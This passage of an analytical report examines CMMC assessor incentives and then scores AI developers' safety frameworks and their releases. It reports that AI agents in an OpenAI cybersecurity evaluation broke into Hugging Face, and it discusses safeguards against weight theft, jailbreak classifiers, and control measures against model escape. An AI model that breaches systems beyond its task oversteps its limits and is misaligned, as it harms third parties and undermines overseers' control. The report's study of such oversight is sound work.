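The assessors were therefore right about more than 99% of individual requirements but wrong about the overall result for one or two of the three firms. A two-person company that hasn't set an inactivity period probably poses little danger. But because a firm must meet every requirement to pass, two competent assessors may easily reach opposite verdicts on the same firm over a small disagreement.

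### The shortage and the bill

By December 2025 the Cyber AB had authorised 92 assessment firms, and there were 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead an assessment. In the 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that 8,350 medium and large companies would need a private assessment, and forecast 4,452 assessments in the fourth year. That would be about 15 that year for each of the 290 lead assessors, which seems manageable.

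But this estimate leaves out small businesses, which make up roughly three quarters of defence contractors. The Pentagon expected about 80,000 companies to need Phase 2 certification, according to *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026). If each needed an assessment every three years, assessors would have to complete about 26,700 a year, and each of the 290 leaders would have to finish one every four days, weekends included. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the programme needed thousands of assessors.

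GAO reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not documented how it would deal with a shortage of assessors. Officials considered the supply outside their control and said they could waive the assessment requirement if necessary. GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme.

Cost estimates also vary widely. In 2021 the Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026), a federal agency that represents small firms in government, estimated that the total cost of compliance could reach $593,800 for a small firm that needed a private assessment and $388,600 for one that could assess itself. By these figures, a small firm that assessed itself would still face about two thirds of the cost.

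Much of that remainder presumably pays for safeguards that contractors had already promised. The Pentagon has imposed the 110 requirements since 2016. Graham (2026), in *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies*, blames the expense on years of delayed compliance rather than on certification. Graham works for Redspin, a CMMC firm, and so has an interest in this explanation, but the SBA's figures also support it. The cost of the outside assessment is still a burden for a small firm, especially one that fails and has to pay for another. ExecutiveGov reports that a mock assessment alone cost $40,000.

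In CyberSheath's 2026 survey of contractors, 63% of those that had undergone a private assessment said they passed at the first attempt (MeriTalk, 2026). Almost all of the assessed companies had paid an adviser to help them prepare, and presumably most expected to pass. More than a third still failed, which suggests that the assessors were not simply selling certificates. The companies that went first were probably better prepared than the rest. If so, the pass rate would have fallen as the programme grew. But nobody rechecked the results, so we don't know how many of the 63% should have failed, or how many of the others failed over something as minor as an inactivity period.

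### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of CMMC and all later milestones. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), Pentagon officials said that CMMC had created "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens", and cited SBA findings that these costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Poireault quotes Dave Schroeder, a national security specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who offered the simpler explanation that too few contractors would have been ready by November.

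Contractors still have to protect the government's information, meet the 110 requirements and assess themselves, and the Pentagon said it would carry out some assessments of its own. But the suspension went further than a delay, because a second memo told officials to remove the requirements for private assessments and Level 3 government assessments from new solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next opportunity, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). CMMC was supposed to replace self-assessment, but Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* observed that self-assessment had become the operative means of verification for now.

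The Pentagon gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. Its members come from several Pentagon offices, the SBA and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026), though the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, would not name them. The task force sent contractors seven questions, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reproduces. One was "Do self-assessments improve cybersecurity posture in practice?" Contractors' opinions are weak evidence on this because they would pay for outside assessments, so the government's own audits are a better source.

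More than 1,100 responses arrived, and over half of respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Davies said in September that the programme should be more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time. This is a fair criticism of a certificate that lasts three years, but the self-assessments still in force have the same weakness.

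In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), former Pentagon chief information officer Katie Arrington argued against loosening the standard. The Cyber AB, whose role depends on the programme, defended the use of private assessors but backed changes to reduce "inconsistent conformity interpretations", which suggests that assessors do apply the same requirements differently. According to the National Law Review, a Senate committee advanced a bill that would give contractors up to $100,000 towards certification.

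By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The Pentagon suspended CMMC before it could find out whether compulsory private assessment makes contractors more secure.

### When the assessed firm pays the assessor

Under CMMC, the contractor chooses its private assessor and pays the fee. An assessor known for strictness may lose customers to a more lenient one, even if no contractor asks for favourable treatment. The code of conduct requires assessors to avoid conflicts of interest, but this one comes from how they are chosen and paid.

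The shortage of assessors may have limited the problem, because an assessor with a long waiting list can fail a client and still have enough work. Fees for repeat assessments even give it a small incentive to fail clients. If thousands of new assessors entered the market, waiting times and prices would fall, but contractors could also shop around for a lenient assessor.

The best evidence on such conflicts comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator on 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, continued to pick and pay their own auditors.

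At the other plants, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so that an auditor's business did not depend on pleasing the plant. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors more if their readings matched the repeat measurements more closely.

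Audits under the old system missed most violations. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement cannot have come just from using more honest or more skilled people.

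The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. More accurate reports do good only if they lead to changes in behavior. In Gujarat they did, and the researchers measured the result in the plants' smoke and wastewater. No study of the CSF or CMMC has measured whether more accurate assessments lead to better security outcomes.

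We can't tell from the experiment which of the changes produced the results. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, or the repeat measurements might have been enough on their own. A smokestack is also easier to recheck than a company's security. Two technicians with the same instrument should get similar readings, whereas the Pentagon's auditors and assessors disagreed about what counts as disabling an account. And Gujarat's auditors may have been more corrupt than American ones. CMMC is clearly less lenient than Gujarat's old system, since 37% of clients fail at the first attempt. But the incentive is the same, and CMMC had neither random assignment nor central payment to counter it.

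### Whistleblowers, scans and government inspectors

Three other kinds of check do not rely on a private assessor paid by the contractor. Each would reveal different faults at a company like the medical billing firm from earlier sections, which never tested its backups and left an old server out of its profile.

The False Claims Act allows a private person to sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep part of the money recovered. An insider can know things that no assessor would find in a short visit, such as that a manager entered a score without looking at the computers. If the billing firm had falsely told a federal agency that it tested its backups every quarter, the technician responsible for the tests would know.

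However, the law punishes only companies that knew their claims were false or were reckless about the truth, so it would not cover honest mistakes like those British departments made. A small contractor may also have no security staff apart from the person who calculated the score. The law is also slow. MORSECORP and Georgia Tech both settled more than four years after reporting their scores, and the sensitive information could have been exposed throughout. Claims to private customers are not covered, so a firm that exaggerates its CSF tier to win ordinary business faces no penalty under the law. The law's main benefit is probably deterrence, because an executive who must affirm compliance every year has a reason to ask whether the score is right.

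Scanning doesn't require cooperation from anyone inside the company. Software checks the internet-facing parts of a network for open services and known flaws. It could find the billing firm's forgotten server, which the profile omits, if the people running the scan know which internet addresses belong to the firm. Scans can also run every week, which addresses Davies's complaint about single points in time. They cover the two measures with the best evidence, closing unneeded services and installing updates quickly.

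The National Security Agency offers such scans to defence contractors free of charge. GAO reports that by August 2025 more than 1,300 companies were using them, and more than 500 used a service that imitates an attacker inside the network. These companies are a tiny part of the industry and, because they volunteered, are probably more careful than average. The Department of Homeland Security's scanning figures have the same limitation. GAO also notes that the NSA's services would only partly address some of the CMMC requirements, even if every contractor took part. A scan from outside cannot show whether backups restore, whether staff copy files to unprotected drives or whether a former employee still has a key to the building.

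Government assessors can look at all of these. Contractors must give them full access to their facilities, systems and staff, so an assessor could ask the technician to restore a file during the visit. The assessors don't depend on the contractor for their next job. But the Pentagon's assessors had assessed only 357 organisations by October 2024, and they usually plan a visit three to six months ahead, which gives a company time to prepare. They choose contractors based on the importance of their work and the threats they face, so the results don't describe the typical contractor. Choosing this way may still be the best use of a small staff.

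A second experiment in Gujarat supports that view. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists sharply increased the number of government inspections at randomly chosen plants and found that compliance improved only slightly. The regulator's inspectors were already focusing on the plants they suspected of extreme pollution, and most of the extra visits went to plants where there was less pollution to find.

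### What a credible assessment needs

An assessor should not depend on the assessed company for future work. The Pentagon could achieve this without hiring thousands of inspectors by collecting fees from contractors and randomly assigning qualified private assessors. The case for this rests mainly on one experiment in another field, but that experiment was randomised and measured outcomes, and no other arrangement discussed here has evidence as strong.

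Somebody also has to recheck a random sample of the assessors' results. The Gujarat reform included such checks, and the authorisation of CMMC assessors went wrong partly because nobody did them. The sample can be small. If the government rechecked 5% of assessments, a firm that passed 20 undeserving clients a year would have a 64% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 26,700 assessments a year, this would mean about 1,300 rechecks, far more than the Pentagon's assessors have managed so far. But Gujarat's technicians repeated only some of the measurements, and the Pentagon's assessors could retest only a few of the most important requirements.

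The requirements must be specific enough for two assessors to agree on whether a firm meets them, and a trivial disagreement should not decide the result. The dispute over inactive accounts shows that this is hard to achieve even with a detailed list. Hiring an assessor to confirm that a firm is at Tier 3 of the CSF would add little until someone defined Tier 3 precisely.

Assessors need to examine working systems, and the company should not make the final decision about which ones. GovAssure's reviewers had to rely on evidence that departments had collected. Regular scans could reveal systems that the company has left out, and would also show whether it kept up its security between visits.

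A bad result must also have consequences. Gujarat's regulator could punish plants that exceeded the limits, and CMMC would have denied contracts to companies that failed. That threat also made CMMC politically fragile, because companies that might lose contracts had a strong reason to lobby against the assessments. The Pentagon gave CMMC's opponents a strong argument by setting a deadline before there were enough assessors to meet it. It might have done better to start with the few thousand contractors that hold the most sensitive information, pay part of the cost for the smallest, and expand the requirement only as fast as the supply of competent assessors grew.

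## What outside scorecards say about AI developers' frameworks

CMMC's assessors could look at a contractor's systems and question its staff. The people who score AI developers rely mainly on what the developers publish, sometimes with answers to a questionnaire. Their scores are therefore good evidence of what companies have promised, but much weaker evidence of what happens inside them.

### Scoring the text of twelve frameworks

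*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frontier safety frameworks change, describes SaferAI's assessment of these frameworks as the most thorough to date. SaferAI, a non-profit that researches AI risk management, published the assessment in December 2025 and later revised it. Its researchers read the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one and scored them on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process.

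A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, had the lowest score at 8%. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from among the twelve companies would still score about 50%. SaferAI deliberately set the standard above current practice, so 34% does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what is needed.

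One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company has a clear policy of stopping development when its safeguards fall short. Amazon scored 25%. Its framework says of models that reach a dangerous threshold that "we will not deploy the model until we have implemented appropriate safeguards". This promise is firmly worded but covers only the model's release, not its development, and it is unclear whether "deploy" includes use by Amazon's own staff.

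That criterion makes up 20% of a group about thresholds, which makes up 65% of the risk analysis dimension, which makes up a quarter of the total:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 3.25% of the overall score

Amazon's 25% for its promise not to deploy therefore contributes about 0.8 points to its overall score of 18%. A complete and unconditional promise to stop would add only 2.4 more. Amazon got 74% for its security measures, the best result of the twelve. It gave nearly three pages of specifics, such as the encryption standards it uses, which earned it 90% for precision and 50% for proof that the measures are sufficient. SaferAI's researchers did not test whether the encryption was in use. Security contributes about 3.2 points to Amazon's total, four times as much as its promise not to deploy.

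The lowest scores are the most informative, because graders are unlikely to be wrong about a missing commitment. All twelve companies scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. None scored above 10% for looking for unidentified kinds of risk, or for setting a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attacks they must withstand. The median score for measures against a model escaping its developer's control was 6%. A company may do any of these things without saying so, but outsiders can't hold it to a commitment it hasn't made.

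High scores are less informative because SaferAI checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could earn credit for a danger threshold it had set far too high. Companies outside the five leading developers got the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI suggests that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

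G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, partly because it promises an external audit every year. SaferAI, which gave the score, had helped G42 write its framework. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score, so a sceptic can check them, but its role in writing the framework still matters to anyone relying on the score.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies from A to F in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. The institute's staff gathered evidence under 37 indicators, using company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven reviewers, most of them academics, then each graded only the domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged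 their grades.

The table compares the July grades for frameworks with those in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Frameworks, December 2025 | Frameworks, July 2026 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ (1.32) |
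| Z.ai | D− | D− | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F (0.33) |

Letter grades can make small changes look large. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the 2.3 boundary. The frameworks grade also measures more than frameworks. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a framework, yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. Their grade is one step below that of xAI, which has a framework.

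Anthropic's rise to a B− is the strangest change, because in the same edition the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models become too dangerous. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also praised the detail of Anthropic's framework and its provisions for outside review, which may have outweighed that retreat. But a new reviewer had joined the panel since December, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so we cannot tell how much of the rise reflects a better framework and how much reflects the change in reviewers.

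The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI risk. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Both belong to the domain on information sharing, so they affect the overall grade but not the one for frameworks. Some reviewers are outspoken critics of the industry. The institute quotes one of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, calling the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A friendlier panel would probably have given higher grades, but it might well have ranked the companies in much the same order.

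A more basic limitation is that the institute has to assume companies' official reports are true. It does not grade how well they protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough. Disclosure can also hurt a company's grade. OpenAI was the only company to explain when its outside tests took place relative to its own use of a model, and it said the tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. Reviewers could criticise that, but they had less to criticise when a company disclosed nothing about its timing. Breach statistics can also make companies that disclose more look worse.

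### Frameworks that change after someone has scored them

SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but a rating goes out of date when the company rewrites its framework. Readers then depend on the company to tell them what has changed.

To measure how often companies do so, Zhu collected every public version that could be found of the twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it or how strongly it binds the company. For each material change, Zhu judged whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

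Companies failed to identify 64% of the changes to their commitments. Under a more lenient test, which accepts a vague mention of the commitment or its general type, they missed 30%. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Companies failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

Google DeepMind's framework shows a typical loss of precision. An earlier version had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates", which makes it harder for an outsider to tell when a model has reached the threshold. The company may have had a good reason for the change, such as finding that nobody could measure a doubling.

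Zhu's percentages depend heavily on judgement. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the entries individually, and no other person coded them independently. Under Zhu's rules, a commitment that became stricter in one way and looser in another counts as weakened. These choices could move the figures by several points, but they would have to be badly one-sided to reduce three quarters to less than half.

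A framework can also become less demanding without any change to its text. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. If a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a company could conclude that its own model adds little risk and needs less protection than before, but its score for the framework document would stay the same.

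### The White House promises of 2023

In an older study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues tested whether AI companies had kept eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Fifteen companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. The researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024, so their results describe the industry as it was two years ago.

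The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%). The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%.

Companies did not always have to do much to earn a yes. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a government consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

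A no could mean that the company had broken its promise or only that it had published no proof. This ambiguity matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because none of the other five companies scored above two thirds, so the average can't have been more than 21%. Companies have good reasons to keep some security details secret, but at least one company got a yes on each of the three questions about weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

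Two researchers separately scored every company on yes-or-no questions and gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases, or 76%. If both had answered at random, with yes about half the time, they would have agreed in about 50%. The whole team discussed the remaining cases until it reached agreement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on how vague the promises were, such as the promise to "advance privacy" in general.

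### Do the rankings agree?

Nine companies appear in at least two of the three scorecards.

| Company | White House promises, to end of 2024 | SaferAI, frameworks from 2025 | AI Safety Index, frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B− |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C− |
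| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | D |

The scorecards rank the companies in a similar order. For the eight companies that appear in both of the first two columns, the rank correlation is 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The main disagreement is over Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI scores Meta a point higher because Meta describes more explicitly how its models could cause harm, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases like "if deemed necessary". The index's reviewers, who also saw evidence about the companies' conduct, put Google DeepMind ahead.

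However, this agreement confirms less than it seems to. The institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. All three scorecards also rely heavily on company publications, so a company that publishes a lot tends to do well in each. We would expect much the same scores if OpenAI and Anthropic were simply better than their rivals at writing about safety.

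The percentages are not comparable across columns. OpenAI gets 83% on a measure of whether it has done something towards a vague promise, and 33% when SaferAI compares its framework with an ambitious standard. Neither percentage measures how much of OpenAI's risk is under control.

### Profiles and maturity scales for AI

A company could describe itself more systematically by using the current and target profiles in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. NIST has published a profile for generative AI, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote another for general-purpose models. Both are shared guides rather than descriptions of any one organisation, so a developer that followed the Berkeley guide would still have to write down which outcomes it achieves now.

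Outsiders can also try to fill in such a document for a company. Wang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Barrett, Newman and Nonnecke that assessed AI companies against NIST's framework. The same difficulty applies here, because an outsider can fill in the "incident response" entry only from what the company has published.

Other researchers have built maturity models on the AI RMF, in which an organisation answers graded questions about how fully it carries out each activity. These models restore something like the tiers NIST left out. They would also bring back the weakness British auditors found in departments' ratings of their own systems, unless somebody checked the answers. An AI company could honestly report a mature process for testing models even if its tests fail to reveal what the models can do.

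None of the three scorecards has an indicator for whether a developer has written an AI RMF profile or rated its own maturity. Developers may be doing either privately, just as most companies keep their CSF profiles private. But customers and governments can't check a private profile, and a published one would help mainly if it stated specific outcomes that outsiders could test.

### Why AI has no list of 110 requirements

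AI developers have not agreed on an equivalent of the 110 requirements behind the SPRS score. A table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows that companies use different risk categories and different names for their thresholds, such as Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels" and Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds". METR describes every company's policy as unique and notes that Nvidia and Cohere focus more on risks in particular fields of use.

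One reason is a lack of evidence. There are no insurance claims or breach records for AI-assisted pandemics, and a defence that stops misuse of one model may fail on the next. For loss of control, researchers do not yet know which measures would be enough.

Companies also distribute their models differently. A developer can monitor requests and block suspicious users if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it lets people download the weights. A single list of requirements would therefore be impossible for some companies to meet or too weak for others. Wang and colleagues found a version of this problem in the White House commitments, which included protecting model weights even for companies that mostly did not develop models.

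Without a common list of requirements, whoever designs a scorecard has to choose the requirements and their weights, and these choices can decide who comes first. SaferAI gives governance a quarter of the total, and Anthropic's lead depends on it. If we drop governance and average the other three dimensions, OpenAI moves ahead with about 33% to Anthropic's 29%, and G42 falls from third place to fifth. Although there is no obvious reason to drop governance, there is no agreed reason to weight it at 25% rather than 10% or 40%.

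The missing list also makes a score harder to correct. When MORSECORP's consultant replaced the company's score of 104 with −142, both scores came from the same rules, so somebody must have been wrong about the company's computers. An AI developer that thinks it deserves 60% instead of 34% may be disputing what its framework promises, what a good framework should contain or how much each part should count, and an inspection of its offices would not settle the last two.

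A common list could most promisingly start with the security of model weights, because developers can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity. If a company adopted the best provisions found across the twelve frameworks, SaferAI would give it 74% for security but only 40% for safeguards against misuse. Google DeepMind already links its thresholds to a scale of security levels from RAND, a research organisation. A list could require, for instance, multi-factor login for everyone who can reach the weights, a record of every attempt to copy them, and regular tests by hired attackers. An assessor with access could check each of these measures, though they would not show whether a model was dangerous.

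## What AI developers did when their frameworks applied

A release tests a frontier safety framework in a way that a scorecard cannot, because the developer has to decide whether to keep a promise when doing so has a downside. To judge whether the framework made a difference, we can ask whether the developer wrote down a condition beforehand, whether the model met it, whether the developer then did what it had promised, and whether it would probably have done much the same without a framework. The last question is the hardest because nobody can rerun the launch without the framework, but a company's stated reasons and its behaviour in similar cases give some clues.

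| Release | Condition written down? | Condition met? | Promised action taken? | Similar action without a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Yes | Yes, because Anthropic could not rule out the danger | Yes | Probably weaker safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Not for cyberattacks | – | Anthropic restricted the release without having promised to | Yes |
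| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Probably some of it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, shelved September 2026) | No published condition that OpenAI cited | It failed internal tests | OpenAI cancelled the release | Probably |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | Yes, but OpenAI calls the wording ambiguous | Disputed | In part | – |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update (Google, February 2026) | Yes | Probably | Google says so | Unclear |
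| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI, August 2025) | Yes | Yes, on a plain reading | No | – |

These releases are not a representative sample. The two Claude models and the two Astra models attracted attention because a company added safeguards or held something back. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, picked out the other three because it believed the companies had evaded or ignored their own rules. Releases where a framework applied without dispute rarely make the news.

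### Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), had a series of AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models of a certain degree of danger. Every Anthropic model before Claude Opus 4 had launched with Level 2 safeguards, which included training the model to refuse to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Level 3 called for defences against sophisticated non-state attackers.

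According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a model needed the next level of safeguards if it reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that it was far enough below one. Anthropic could not determine whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold for weapons, so it launched the model with Level 3 safeguards and presented this as a precaution. But under the rule as Anthropic described it, this doubt alone probably made the safeguards compulsory. Critics had complained that Anthropic changed an earlier commitment before the launch. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered whether leaving the threshold question open meant the company had technically not broken that commitment.

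The safeguards were substantial. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check questions and answers and block those that would help somebody make such a weapon. It offered rewards to people who found ways round them. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access. It also began to limit how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabits per second (both invented figures), a thief would need about nine days to copy them, and the company might notice in time.

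The RSP seems to have caused much of this work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had started on Level 3 although its latest model at the time did not need it. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of such policies and later joined Anthropic. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argues that, without something very much like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with weapons.

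His explanation is mostly about coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and somebody had to decide who deserved an exemption. Many of these people had other priorities, but a public goal with a senior officer responsible for it gave them a reason to cooperate. When somebody proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report.

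Karnofsky is hardly a neutral witness, but some of what he reports reflects poorly on the RSP. He is unsure whether these defences deserved so much effort, and he worries that the focus on model weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security. Commercial motives can't easily explain the classifiers either, since they use computing power and sometimes annoy paying customers. A framework changed daily practice more clearly in this release than in the other six.

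We know much less about whether the safeguards reduced harm. More than nine months after the launch, Karnofsky wrote that, despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high and could not make a good case that it was low.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework reserves its highest cybersecurity level, Critical, for models that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached this level. The company tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

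Further tests showed that Astra met the Critical threshold, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September. In one test, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. *Path to Astra* also reported that OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI released the model two days after the confirmation, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company limited the most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

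OpenAI named its framework as the reason for these steps. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had changed the framework in April 2025 so that it could consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI did not rely on this change for Astra, and claimed instead that its own safeguards were good enough.

But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that summer. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Existing frameworks did not prevent this, and OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. The Future of Life Institute also reports that in June the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, within days of its public release, and that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. OpenAI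 would probably have tightened its security even without a framework. The framework may have led it to do so earlier and more openly, since OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after forming them.

OpenAI had written the threshold years in advance, but it worked out many of the safeguards as it went along. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered its original framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. It also decided for itself when the new protections were sufficient. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber tasks, up from 59% for an earlier model. Other filters may have stopped the remaining 8.5%, but OpenAI did not announce in advance what failure rate would be too high.

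### Models held back for other reasons

In April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that maintain important software. It kept the model off general sale largely because Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", so the restricted release is weaker evidence that frameworks work than it first appears.

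The version of the RSP then in force had no threshold for cyberattacks. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* disagreed about whether the footnote implied that the RSP had failed to control a dangerous release or that the danger was of a kind the RSP did not cover. Both readings can be true. The RSP did not cover the most pressing danger of Anthropic's most capable model, and the company acted anyway.

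The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, years before any company had such a framework. AI developers evidently sometimes hold back models that worry them without a written rule. This makes Opus 4 slightly weaker evidence that frameworks change behavior, since Anthropic might have taken some precautions without one. However, a framework probably matters more for a classifier, which needs continued help from people across the company, than for restricting a release, which a few executives can do with one decision.

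The RSP did impose one duty in the Mythos case, to publish an account of how the model changed Anthropic's assessment of risk. The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably published it late. The account was due when Anthropic "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic published it with the announcement on 7 April, but some partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks. The RSP did not define public deployment, so Anthropic could answer that only the wider release in April counted.

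A separate deadline applied to models used inside the company. Anthropic had to publish within 30 days of "determining" that such a model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Its staff had been using Mythos since 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. It is unclear whether Anthropic missed this deadline, because the RSP did not specify when the company had to make the determination. The deadline therefore did not constrain Anthropic much.

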